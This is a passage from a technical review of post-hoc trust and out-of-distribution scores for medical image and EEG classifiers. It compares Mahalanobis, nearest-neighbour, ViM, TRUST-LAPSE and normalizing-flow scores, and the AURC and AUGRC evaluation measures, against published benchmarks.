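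Ahuja and colleagues compared shared and separate covariance matrices on a network that classifies handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. At the logits, the AUROC was 92.1% with the shared matrix and 91.8% with separate ones. One layer earlier, it was 75.3% with the shared matrix and 93.5% with separate ones. This fits their argument that a shared covariance is a reasonable approximation only at the output. On one test with photographs, however, the shared matrix did slightly better in the inner layers, at 84.3% against 82.9%.

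Separate matrices also need more data. A covariance matrix for an embedding of 1,024 numbers has 524,800 distinct entries. If a class has only 200 samples, they vary in at most 199 directions, and the estimated variance in the remaining 825 is zero, so the matrix has no inverse and the formula cannot be computed. Sharing one matrix across classes solves this when there are many classes, but a seizure detector has only two, and their combined 400 samples are still too few. Ahuja and colleagues recommend shortening the embedding instead. They average neighbouring values in large layers, then apply principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation. Keeping 99.5% of the variance shortened some embeddings by up to 90%.

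### Nearest neighbours, Residual and ViM

A nearest-neighbour score avoids the Gaussian assumption. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) rescales every embedding to length 1 and uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest training embedding as the mistrust score. Choosing $k$ above 1 makes the score less sensitive to a single bad reference sample. If the reference set contains one recording with a loose electrode, a new recording with the same fault may lie close to it, but the new recording's tenth-nearest neighbour will probably be far away.

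As Gutbrod and colleagues describe it, Residual uses the covariance of all the training embeddings to find the directions with the least variance, then measures how large the new embedding is along those directions only. In the two-dimensional example, with the class mean at zero and only the low-variance direction kept, the offset (4, 0) would score 0 and the offset (0, 4) would score 4. The method relies on unfamiliar inputs standing out in directions where familiar inputs are nearly constant, so it will miss an input that is extreme only in a direction where the training data vary a lot.

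ViM adds information from the logits. It rescales the Residual score to match the size of the logits, which gives a "virtual logit" $v$ for an imaginary unfamiliar class, and combines it with the energy $E(x)$:

$$s_{\mathrm{ViM}}(x)=v(x)+E(x)$$

For example, if two inputs both have a virtual logit of 2 but their energies are −4.07 and −1.07, their scores are −2.07 and 0.93, so the one with the higher energy is more suspicious. Combining the two signals helps if each catches cases that the other misses, but a bad signal can also make the combined score worse than the good signal alone. Gutbrod and colleagues found this with surgical video containing moderate smoke, where energy tended to rank smoky frames as more familiar than clear ones and ViM did worse than Residual alone.

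### How TRUST-LAPSE builds its score

Bhaskhar and colleagues combine a Mahalanobis distance with a measure of direction. They compute the score as follows:

1. They run the input through the trained model and take its embedding from a fully connected hidden layer before the logits.
2. They draw a random fraction of the training samples from every class and compute their embeddings. This is the reference set, which they call a coreset.
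3. They estimate a mean and a separate covariance matrix for each class from the reference set. The distance score $s_{\mathrm{dist}}$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, without the determinant term that Ahuja and colleagues recommend.
4. They compare the input's embedding with each reference embedding $h(x_i)$ by cosine similarity and keep the highest value.
5. They normalise the distance and similarity scores when one has a fixed range and the other does not. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, while the Mahalanobis distance has no upper limit.
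6. They multiply the two scores.

Bhaskhar and colleagues define the similarity score and the product as

$$s_{\mathrm{sim}}(x)=\max_i\frac{h(x)\cdot h(x_i)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(x_i)\rVert},\qquad s_{\mathrm{LSS}}(x)=s_{\mathrm{dist}}(x)\cdot s_{\mathrm{sim}}(x)$$

Cosine similarity measures whether two embeddings point in the same direction and ignores their lengths. The embeddings (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the similarity half of TRUST-LAPSE ranks inputs in exactly the reverse order of a nearest-neighbour score with $k=1$.

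That reversal causes a problem in the formula as printed. An unfamiliar input should have a large distance but a low similarity, so when the two are multiplied, the low similarity offsets the large distance. Suppose a familiar input has a normalised distance of 0.2 and a similarity of 0.9, while an unfamiliar one has 0.8 and 0.2. The products are 0.18 and 0.16, so the familiar input gets the higher mistrust score. Replacing the similarity with 1 minus the similarity gives 0.02 and 0.64, which puts the inputs in the right order.

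The normalisation step probably includes a reversal of this kind, because the product outperformed both of its parts in the experiments. But the paper does not state this explicitly, and its first version, *TRUST-LAPSE* (Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer, 2022), has the same equations. The code page, *TrustLapse*, does not clarify this either. Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer (2023) wrote there that they were still cleaning up the code for release and offered earlier access by email. Anyone who rebuilds the score should check its direction on familiar data before using it.

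Bhaskhar and colleagues describe the product as a logical AND, meaning that mistrust is high only when both parts indicate a problem. This reduces false alarms, but even with the sign corrected, the score misses inputs that only one part detects. For example, an embedding that points in the same direction as a reference sample but is ten times as long has a similarity of 1. One minus the similarity is then zero, so the mistrust score is also zero, however large the Mahalanobis distance.

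### What each part contributes

Bhaskhar and colleagues tested the parts separately to see how each contributed to performance. In the audio test, the model had learned spoken digits. The score had to flag other words and accept digits, including those from a second collection of recordings. They ran similar tests with photographs and handwritten characters. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

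| Score | Audio | Photographs | Handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, shared covariance | 65.8 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance, class-wise covariance | 72.8 | 98.0 | 96.2 |
| Cosine similarity | 65.8 | 98.4 | 98.9 |
| Product of class-wise distance and similarity | 73.9 | 98.9 | 99.0 |

On audio, most of the improvement came from giving each class its own covariance matrix, which added 7 points over a shared matrix. That gain is based on a score of 65.8 for the shared version, but the paper's main results list 68.0, which would reduce the gain to about 5 points. Multiplying by the cosine similarity added only 1.1 points, which is small given that the product's score had a standard deviation of 0.6 across five training runs. On handwriting, cosine similarity alone scored almost as well as the product. The product scored best in all three columns, but never by more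 than 1.1 points over the better of its two factors.

In a second version of the audio test, digits from the second collection counted as inputs to be flagged, although the model classified them well. The AUROC of cosine similarity rose from 65.8 to 81.7, while that of the class-wise distance fell from 72.8 to 50.2. Cosine similarity was therefore largely detecting the change of recordings, while the distance was detecting new words. The product of the two scored 50.6, almost the same as the distance alone. With photographs, the product scored 87.5 on this second version, close to the 88.0 for similarity alone. The product ignored harmless changes in spoken digits, but an engineer cannot assume it will do so in a new kind of data.

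### Choosing the layer

Every distance score depends on which layer supplies the embedding. Early layers respond to edges, shapes and colours, so their embeddings tend to change when a new scanner is used. Late layers keep mainly the information the classifier needs for its task. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that scores from a late layer often missed light smoke in the background because encoding it would do little to help the network identify surgical instruments, the task it was trained for. A maintenance engineer would want the score to detect that change, but ignoring it may be exactly right for a surgeon who only wants to know which instrument is in view.

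A score computed from a late layer can still respond to irrelevant changes. A Mahalanobis distance weights each direction by how much the reference data vary along it, not by how much it matters for the prediction, so it can raise the same kind of false alarm as in the chest X-ray experiment by Badea and colleagues.

The quality of the embedding can matter more than the formula. Bhaskhar and colleagues replaced their audio network, which was 85% accurate on familiar digits, with a simpler one that was 75% accurate. The scores for digits and unfamiliar words then overlapped so much that TRUST-LAPSE could no longer flag the words. This suggests that distance scores may be least useful for weak models, which most need monitoring.

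### Choosing the reference set

A small reference set can work nearly as well as the full training data. In tests by Bhaskhar and colleagues, using 2% of the training data gave an AUROC of 73.85 on audio, compared with 73.99 for all of it. The figures were 85.81 and 86.63 for photographs, and 97.02 and 97.21 for handwriting. The team tried only 2% for EEG, so the experiment does not show whether more clips would have helped.

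An average over all inputs can hide a gap in the reference set. If a rare type of seizure has 30 clips in the training data, a random 2% sample has about a 55% chance of containing none of them. New seizures of that type may then look unfamiliar even though the model was trained on examples of it. Sampling each type separately would prevent this if the types are labelled. A small sample also makes the covariance problem worse. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a 2% sample leaves about 100 per class. That is too few to estimate a class-wise covariance matrix for an embedding of 100 or more numbers, unless the embedding is shortened first.

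The methods also differ in what a hospital or vendor has to keep.

| Score | What must be stored | Class labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Score | Individual samples or embeddings | Yes |
| Mahalanobis distance | Class means and covariance | Yes |
| Nearest neighbour | Individual embeddings | No |
| Residual | Low-variance directions | No |
| ViM | Low-variance directions and a scaling factor | No |
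| TRUST-LAPSE | Class means, covariances and individual embeddings | Yes |

Hospitals often cannot get the training data, for privacy or other reasons. A vendor that refuses to share patients' recordings may still supply class means and a covariance matrix. If neither is available, Bhaskhar and colleagues suggest building the reference set from other samples on which the model is known to perform well. This requires some labelled local cases, and the score then measures distance from those cases rather than from the model's training data.

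They also suggest editing the reference set when the score is wrong. If it keeps flagging correct predictions, staff can add similar samples to the set or remove bad ones. This is far easier than retraining the model, but adding recordings from a new scanner makes future recordings from that scanner look familiar, whether or not the model reads them correctly. Someone should therefore check the labels before adding them.

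The same caution applies to an unseen class. Lee and colleagues show that their distance-based classifier can learn a new class without retraining the network, by adding the class's mean and updating the shared covariance. This works when the system uses the distances to assign the label. If a hospital keeps the original classifier and adds "stroke" only to the reference set, stroke scans will no longer be scored as unfamiliar, but the classifier will still be unable to label them "stroke".

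### Explaining a score with reference samples

Bhaskhar and colleagues propose showing the user, alongside a distance score, the reference samples closest to the new input and those farthest from it. Their example is a handwritten 4 with a trust score of 0.97, where a high score means trustworthy. The closest samples were similar, clearly written 4s, and the farthest were odd-looking 4s. Someone reading a flagged EEG could look at the nearest reference clips and see, for instance, that none of them has the same electrical interference.

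Such a display explains only part of the TRUST-LAPSE score. The similarity half depends on the closest reference sample, but the Mahalanobis half compares the input with a class mean and covariance, which do not correspond to any real recording. Two clips can also be neighbours in the embedding for reasons that a clinician cannot see in the traces. The evidence that these displays help consists of examples that the researchers inspected themselves. These were mostly digits and everyday photographs, which anyone can compare by eye, whereas comparing two 60-second EEG clips takes an expert.

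## Testing whether a score finds the model's own mistakes

A useful trust score gives the model's wrong predictions less trust than its right ones. To test this, researchers run the model on labelled cases not used in training, mark each prediction right or wrong, and check how well the score separates the two groups. The usual measure is the AUROC for errors, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets less trust than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half.

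Even an ideal score will not reach an AUROC of 100% for detecting errors, because some errors are a matter of chance. In the simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues, the well-calibrated model's confidence equalled each prediction's true chance of being right. No score could do better, but its AUROC was 82%, because some predictions with a 90% chance of being right were wrong and some with a 30% chance were right.

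### Risk-coverage curves

Another test is the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. If the score works, the risk falls as the system accepts fewer predictions.

The area under this curve, AURC, summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) defines AURC as the error rate among the $r$ most trusted predictions, averaged over every $r$ from 1 to the total number of predictions.

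AURC depends on both the model's accuracy and the quality of its trust score. Suppose model A gets four of ten cases wrong and its score ranks those four as the least trusted, which is a perfect ranking. Model B gets only one of ten wrong, but its score makes that error the fifth most trusted prediction. The AUROC for detecting errors is 100% for A and 44% for B, which is worse than guessing. Yet B has the better (lower) AURC, at 0.085 compared with 0.113 for A.

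Bernhardt and colleagues avoided risk-coverage curves because these curves also depend on a model's accuracy. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, is usually more accurate than one network, so its curve can be lower even if its confidence is no better at finding errors.

Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, argue that a test should include accuracy. Some scores require changes to the model, such as adding dropout layers, which may make it less accurate, and a measure of ranking alone would not show this. This is a good reason to include accuracy when choosing a whole system, but someone choosing a post-hoc score for a finished model needs to measure only the ranking, because the model's accuracy is already fixed.

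*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) describes another flaw in AURC, which gives too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking. Among 1,000 predictions, an error in first place adds about 11 times as much to the AURC as an error in the middle. In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs, one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than Monte Carlo dropout but a worse AURC. Of its 446 errors, a few very confident ones accounted for much of the difference, and those photographs were ambiguous or had the wrong label. The same could easily happen with medical data, where experts often disagree on the label.

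Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted errors by all predictions instead of only the accepted ones. The area under the resulting curve, AUGRC, depends on the accuracy $a$ and the AUROC for errors in a simple way:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The first term is the penalty for poor ranking, and the second is the penalty for making errors at all. Model A has an AUGRC of 0.080, all of it from the second term. Model B has an AUGRC of 0.055, of which 0.050 comes from poor ranking. B is still the better system, but the formula shows that its score is the part to replace. With this measure, an error ranked first counts only twice as much as one ranked in the middle.

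### Nine scores on six medical datasets

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores on the following tasks. The last column gives the performance of their standard classifier.

| Dataset | Task | Classifier performance |
|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST | 11 organs in abdominal CT slices | 90% accuracy |
| PathMNIST | Nine classes of colon tissue under the microscope | 84% accuracy |
| TissueMNIST | Eight types of kidney cell | 66% accuracy |
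| BUSI | Normal, benign or malignant breast ultrasound | 74% accuracy |
| RSNA Pneumonia | Signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays | 87% AUROC |
| EyePACS | Sight-threatening diabetic eye disease | 90% AUROC |

Four of the nine scores were softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout, the Trust Score and DOCTOR, which uses the sum of the squared class probabilities. The Laplace approximation and SWAG estimate a range of plausible weights for the network and average the predictions over those weights. DUQ measures distances to class centres, and ConfidNet is a second network that estimates the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. The ninth was the average confidence of an ensemble of three networks. SWAG, DUQ and the ensemble need special training, so a hospital could not add them to a finished model.

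The team trained the models five times from different random starting points. They kept the architecture and the use of dropout in training the same wherever possible, because a dropout score and the softmax confidence of a network trained without dropout would come from two different classifiers.

No method beat softmax confidence consistently across the datasets. Ensembles improved accuracy, for instance from 66% to 68% on TissueMNIST, but were not consistently better at finding the remaining errors. The team got the same result with two other network architectures, though they left SWAG, DUQ and ConfidNet out of that comparison because of the computation they required.

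Some of the comparisons are weak. The BUSI test set has only about 156 images, so a model with 74% accuracy makes about 40 errors on it. The team also could not get DUQ to work well on two datasets. DUQ's accuracy on BUSI was 56%, so its result there is weak evidence about its quality as a score. PathMNIST's training and test images come from different clinical centres, so it is not a pure test of in-domain errors.

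The AUROC for errors was above 75% on every dataset, which is much better than chance. But Bernhardt and colleagues found that for most datasets, many errors still got through at a false alarm rate of 20%. This can happen because the scores of right and wrong predictions overlap. If they follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 75% means that 45% of errors get through at that false alarm rate. For a model that gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, staff would review 235 cases and catch 55 errors, and the error rate among the accepted cases would fall from 10% to about 6%. With an AUROC of 90%, only 17% of errors would get through.

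The Trust Score did much worse than the other scores on TissueMNIST and RSNA Pneumonia, though it did well elsewhere. Two-dimensional maps of the embeddings showed that the classes were less clearly separated on those two datasets. This fits the formula, since an input in a region where classes overlap has close neighbours in several of them, so the ratio of distances depends largely on chance. The maps are only indirect evidence, because flattening an embedding to two dimensions distorts distances. A hospital can still check how well the classes separate in its own model before relying on the Trust Score.

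### Counting every kind of failure together

Bernhardt and colleagues mainly tested errors on familiar inputs. Jaeger and colleagues, working on the same problem in 2022, argued that a deployed score has to catch failures whatever their cause. They objected that researchers tested misclassified and OOD inputs separately, and that those tests covered few realistic changes in the data. Their benchmark used one measure, AURC, for ordinary errors, altered images and unseen classes, and softmax confidence did best overall.

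Traub and colleagues later used the same benchmark to compare AURC with AUGRC. The top three of the 13 scores differed between the two measures on five of the six datasets. This does not refute the result for softmax confidence, because they were comparing the measures rather than looking for a new best score. But it does mean that a small difference in rank between two scores is weak evidence that one is better.

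Softmax confidence is not good enough, even though it is the best available score. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) extended this work to four biomedical tasks in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*. None of the scores they tested could reliably prevent silent failures (wrong predictions that nobody flags) across a range of distribution shifts.

### Has newer work overturned the result?

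For classifiers, most of the newer evidence agrees with the earlier benchmarks. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether a prediction deserves trust if it survives small changes to the input. They altered each image in six ways, such as rotating, blurring or brightening it slightly, and recorded how often the label stayed the same and how much the confidence changed. Across 201 evaluations on everyday and medical images, the resulting score was worse on average at finding errors than softmax confidence in every family of models. For one common type of network, its AUROC was 5.7 points lower and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

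They also explain why. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the top two logits and $\Delta$ the change in the logits that an alteration causes. The label can flip only if

$$\gamma\le\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the gap between the top two is 3, so the logits must move a Euclidean distance of at least 2.12 to change the predicted class. Predictions with a small gap flip easily, but softmax confidence is already low for most of those. The alterations could add information only if, among predictions with the same gap, the logits of wrong predictions moved further. At a fixed gap, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 51.5%, barely better than chance. On retinal scans, many wrong predictions were also stable under the alterations.

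The score did help when something had corrupted the confidence itself. It did better than the logit gap on photographs with added noise, but not with other kinds of change. *RAT* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that its score, the robust radius, beat the softmax baseline on many benchmarks. The robust radius measures how far an input must move before the prediction changes. This result does not directly contradict Kalita and Singh, because *RAT* moves the input in a direction chosen to change the prediction, while a slight rotation or blur is not chosen for that purpose.

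Adding distance to confidence does not necessarily help either. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested this in one experiment, with one classifier, on everyday photographs in ten classes. The distance between embeddings was less informative about errors than confidence was, though still somewhat informative, and combining the two detected errors less well than confidence alone. Kalita and Singh also cite a large 2026 benchmark of medical images under distribution shift, by Steinmetz and colleagues, in which no score was best across all settings. This supports softmax confidence less strongly than the 2022 result does, but it does not identify a score to replace it.

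### Segmentation gives a different answer

A segmentation model outlines an organ or tumour by classifying every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. A hospital needs one score for the whole outline. Averaging the uncertainty over all voxels works poorly because, as Zenk and colleagues note, the average partly depends on the object's size.

Pairwise Dice performed best in a comparison of a range of methods on five public collections of 3D scans. It runs several networks on the same scan and averages the Dice score over all pairs of their outlines. The Dice score of two outlines is twice their overlap divided by their combined size, so two outlines of 100 voxels each that share 80 have a score of 160/200, or 0.8. A low average means that the networks disagree about where the organ is.

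*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a liver segmentation model already in use. Three readers graded the model's outlines on 400 scans from the hospital's own database and 100 from an external one. An outline counted as a failure if most readers judged that it needed major editing. The paper also introduced a variant, pairwise surface Dice, which compares only the boundaries of the outlines and tolerates differences of up to 2 mm. The table gives the AUROC for detecting failures, in per cent.

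| Score | Internal scans (13 failures) | External scans (5 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 64 | 60 |
| Energy | 55 | 37 |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 78 | 97 |
| Pairwise Dice | 91 | 100 |
| Pairwise surface Dice | 97 | 100 |

With only 18 failures, the exact figures are uncertain. The 95% interval for softmax confidence on the internal scans runs from 45 to 80. But the Dice scores' advantage is large and consistent with the earlier benchmark, so softmax confidence is a poor default for segmentation. The Dice scores needed little extra computation here because the deployed model already consisted of five networks. A hospital with a single network, or with a product that returns only the final outline, cannot compute them.

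Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) address that situation in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*. Their two scores use the Mahalanobis distance to a labelled reference set and need no access to the model's internals. On prostate and hippocampus MRI from several sites, both scores were competitive with pairwise Dice.

Joham and colleagues ranked the cases within each site, which is a stricter test than pooling them. Suppose a model fails on 5 of 100 scans at one hospital and on 50 of 100 at another. A score that only separates the second hospital's scanner from the first's has an AUROC of 78% on the pooled scans. Its AUROC within each hospital is 50%, so a radiologist cannot use it to decide which outlines to check.

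### Do OOD detectors answer the wrong question?

That scanner-recognising score would detect OOD scans perfectly but would not help find individual errors. Zenk and colleagues make the same point about moving a model to a new hospital, where every scan is technically OOD but only some of the outlines may fail.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that scores from an ordinary classifier are unsuited even to finding OOD inputs. It extends a position paper that the same team published at the machine-learning conference ICML 2025. Bomatter and Gouk cite the two papers separately, but both make the same argument and should not count as independent support.

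According to Li and colleagues, an output-based score measures how unsure the model is about which known label fits, and a distance score measures how far the input's features are from the training features. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

They argue against distance scores because a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, and the embeddings of the two animals overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

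Even when the embedding contains the necessary information, a detector may not isolate the directions that carry it. On larger networks, keeping only the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one set of images made detection worse on others.

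Output-based scores fail for a different reason, which is that familiar inputs can also produce uncertain outputs. When a familiar photograph contains several objects, the model rightly spreads probability across several labels. Li and colleagues tested whether output-based scores could separate such photographs from photographs of new classes, and the AUROC was only about 60%. Collecting more training data does not solve this. It reduces uncertainty about the model's weights, so methods that measure that uncertainty, including ensembles, become less useful for finding unfamiliar inputs.

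Their evidence doesn't fully support their claim that some of the error is "irreducible". A classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar embeddings still could not separate them, but it was linear, and a method that can draw curved boundaries might do better. They also accept that pre-training on many classes generally helps.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) attributes some apparent failures to faulty tests. In one widely used benchmark, the set of "unfamiliar" inputs included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper presents this as an additional problem, not a refutation, and such an error does not explain the result for cats and dogs, where the unseen class really was new.

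The objection is also weaker when the aim is to find errors. A photograph with several objects is not OOD, but a classifier may well get it wrong, so flagging it can be useful. For a familiar case, a clinician wants to know something close to whether the model is unsure which label fits. This helps explain why softmax confidence can be hard to beat at finding errors but poor at recognising new classes.

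A generative model, which learns what the training data look like without using labels, might seem a better way to find unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues doubt this too. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input $x$ is OOD depend on a ratio:

$$\frac{p(\mathrm{OOD}\mid x)}{p(\mathrm{ID}\mid x)}\propto\frac{p(x\mid\mathrm{OOD})}{p(x\mid\mathrm{ID})}$$

A model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same probability, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Its AUROC is 86%. A bad model that centres the familiar data far below 0 gives larger values lower probabilities, so it ranks them as more likely to be unfamiliar and reaches an AUROC of 92%.

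Describing the training data better does not guarantee better detection, but it may still work well in practice. Bomatter and Gouk found that on EEG, scores from a generative model detected altered recordings far better than softmax confidence did, while softmax confidence was better at predicting errors on familiar recordings. Their most accurate system used both.

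## Testing on medical images: unseen classes and changed scanners

Softmax confidence is among the best scores for finding a classifier's mistakes on familiar images, but it is much worse at recognising unfamiliar ones. The broadest medical evidence comes from OpenMIBOOD, in which Gutbrod and colleagues trained three classifiers and tested how well 24 post-hoc scores separated familiar images from changed ones, using 14 datasets that differ from the training data to varying degrees.

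| What the classifier does | Covariate shift | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds dividing cells in small crops of tumour tissue | Other scanners | Other tumour types, some from dogs | Cells prepared with other stains |
| Names the instrument in video of gallbladder surgery | Medium or heavy smoke | Other instruments and operations | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| Separates Alzheimer's from normal brains on MRI | Another scanner, another type of MRI | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | Hearts, abdomens |

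They ranked the 24 scores by AUROC on the near-OOD images, where they considered a missed detection most dangerous. The table gives this AUROC, in per cent, for nine of the scores.

| Score | Cells | Surgery | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 96.1 |
| ViM | 62.7 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| Residual | 65.8 | 77.0 | 96.7 | 79.8 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 78.6 |
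| Nearest neighbour | 61.6 | 55.4 | 97.7 | 71.6 |
| ODIN | 61.4 | 41.8 | 59.5 | 54.2 |
| Softmax confidence | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 55.8 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 53.0 |
| Energy | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 48.8 |

Scores that use the embedding did best, and those that use only the outputs performed close to chance. But results varied widely between image types. ViM was almost perfect on brain scans and poor on cells, so a hospital cannot assume that it will get close to the 80.7% average on its own images.

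The figures are also less precise than they look, because there were few familiar test images: 251 cell crops, 427 surgical frames (all from a single operation) and 181 brain scans. Scores with adjustable settings also had some advantage, because the team tuned them on samples from the near-OOD datasets.

### Why the 96% is misleading

The multi-layer Mahalanobis score leads the table by 15 points, but it had an advantage over the other scores because the team fitted its layer weights partly on OOD images with the same kinds of change as the test images.

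The score also mostly detects changes in how the images were made. The cell images show this clearly, because some datasets differ from the training data only in the scanner and others only in the type of tumour.

| What changed | Mahalanobis, several layers | ViM | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner only (two datasets) | 98.6 and 99.8 | 59.0 and 60.5 | 51.7 and 55.0 |
| Tumour type only (two datasets) | 71.5 and 73.8 | 62.0 and 50.7 | 60.2 and 53.7 |
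| Tumour type, plus scanner or stain (five datasets) | 99.0 to 99.7 | 61.1 to 69.1 | 51.8 to 58.9 |

With images from a new scanner, the multi-layer score's AUROC was about 99%, and adding a new tumour type barely changed it. With the same scanner, hospital and stain, the AUROC fell to between 71% and 74%. Gutbrod and colleagues attribute this to the early layers, where a change of equipment is more likely to show. ViM's advantage over softmax confidence also disappears on these two datasets, where both average about 56%.

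Failing to detect a new tumour type may not do much harm in this task, because "dividing cell" is still a correct label in another tumour and the classifier may well choose it. A stroke on a brain scan is a more serious test because none of the available labels is correct.

### Higher confidence on foreign instruments

The surgical classifier was more confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones, the reverse of the pattern that output-based scores rely on. When it labelled an instrument as a grasper, its average softmax confidence was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames from robotic kidney operations on pigs, which show instruments it had never learned. The output-based scores had an average AUROC of 33.7% on those frames, meaning that they were usually higher for an unfamiliar frame than for a familiar one.

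This may be because most of the foreign frames lay near the grasper class in a map of the embeddings. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the classifier tends to use this label for instruments that do not clearly belong to any other class. Reversing the score would not fix the problem, because softmax confidence was usually lower on the far-OOD cell images than on in-distribution images, with an AUROC of 80.9%.

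The classifier was also more confident in its "no instrument" label on images of bowel polyps than on familiar frames. This counts as a failure in the benchmark, but 990 of the 1,000 polyp images contain no instrument, so the label is correct for those.

### Why rankings from everyday photographs did not carry over

Gutbrod and colleagues compared their rankings with those from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Output-based scores tended to do better on the photographs and embedding-based scores on the medical images, so a hospital that chose the top score from a photograph benchmark would probably have chosen the wrong one. ViM, which uses both outputs and embeddings, came closest to working on both types of image, with an average AUROC of 72.1% on ImageNet.

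They suggest two reasons but leave testing them to later research. The first is that medical images vary less, with a typical spread in pixel brightness of about 0.15 on the cell and surgery images, compared with 0.23 on ImageNet. The second is that medical classifiers tend to have few classes. Both could make the embeddings of familiar images form compact groups, so that an unfamiliar image stands out.

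The output also contains less information when there are few classes. In the brain task, which has only two, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 53.5% on the near-OOD scans both with and without temperature scaling.

Another study supports the idea that the number of classes matters. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier of 11 organs on CT slices and a classifier of two grades of brain tumour on MRI. With 11 classes, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 85.5% and the Mahalanobis distance 64.7%. With two classes, softmax confidence had 46.6% and the Mahalanobis distance 80.9%. The tests also differ in other ways, including image size and the kinds of unfamiliar input, so they do not isolate the effect of class number. The 11-class result does show that embedding-based scores are not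 always better than softmax confidence on medical images.

### What a normalizing flow could and could not detect

Lotfi and colleagues were testing a new score based on a normalizing flow, a generative model that turns complicated data into a simple bell-shaped distribution through a series of reversible steps. Each step splits the embedding into two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It leaves $x_1$ alone and rescales and shifts $x_2$ by amounts that small networks $s$ and $t$ compute from $x_1$:

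$$y_1=x_1,\qquad y_2=x_2\,e^{s(x_1)}+t(x_1)$$

For example, if $x_2=3$, the scale factor $e^{s(x_1)}$ is 2 and the shift is 1, then $y_2=7$. Anyone who knows $x_1$ can undo the step, since $(7-1)/2=3$. This makes it possible to calculate exactly how probable an embedding $x$ is under the model. If $f$ is the whole series of steps and $p_Z$ the bell-shaped distribution, then

$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

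The last term accounts for how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space around $x$. A low probability is the warning sign. The team trained the flow on embeddings from five stages of the classifier, including early ones, without changing the classifier.

On the brain tumour task, the flow had an AUROC of 84.6%, compared with 80.9% for the Mahalanobis distance and 80.7% for ViM, but the result depended heavily on what had changed in the data.

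| Type of change | AUROC | Familiar scans flagged when 95% of changed scans are caught |
|---|---|---|
| Organ: abdomen or lower spine | 100 | 0% |
| Modality: another type of MRI, or CT | 94.4 | 23% |
| Image fault: noise, motion, poor alignment and others | 91.0 | 24% |
| Population: children, patients in sub-Saharan Africa | 70.3 | 78% |
| Diagnosis: stroke, white-matter lesions, epilepsy surgery, healthy brain | 68.4 | 73% |

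The overall figure of 84.6% is an average weighted by the number of scans of each kind, and nearly half of the changed scans had image faults or showed other organs. For a hospital mainly worried about unseen diseases, 68.4% is the relevant figure. Even that average is raised by white-matter lesions, at 84.6%. The figure was 59.0% for stroke scans and 62.7% for healthy brains. The classifier can only output "high-grade tumour" or "low-grade tumour", so it would give a healthy person a tumour grade, and the score would often fail to flag it.

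More than half of the familiar test scans, 80 of 155, came from a hospital in Bern that had supplied no training data, and the score was supposed to accept them. This made the test stricter, because a score that reacted strongly to any new hospital would have done worse.

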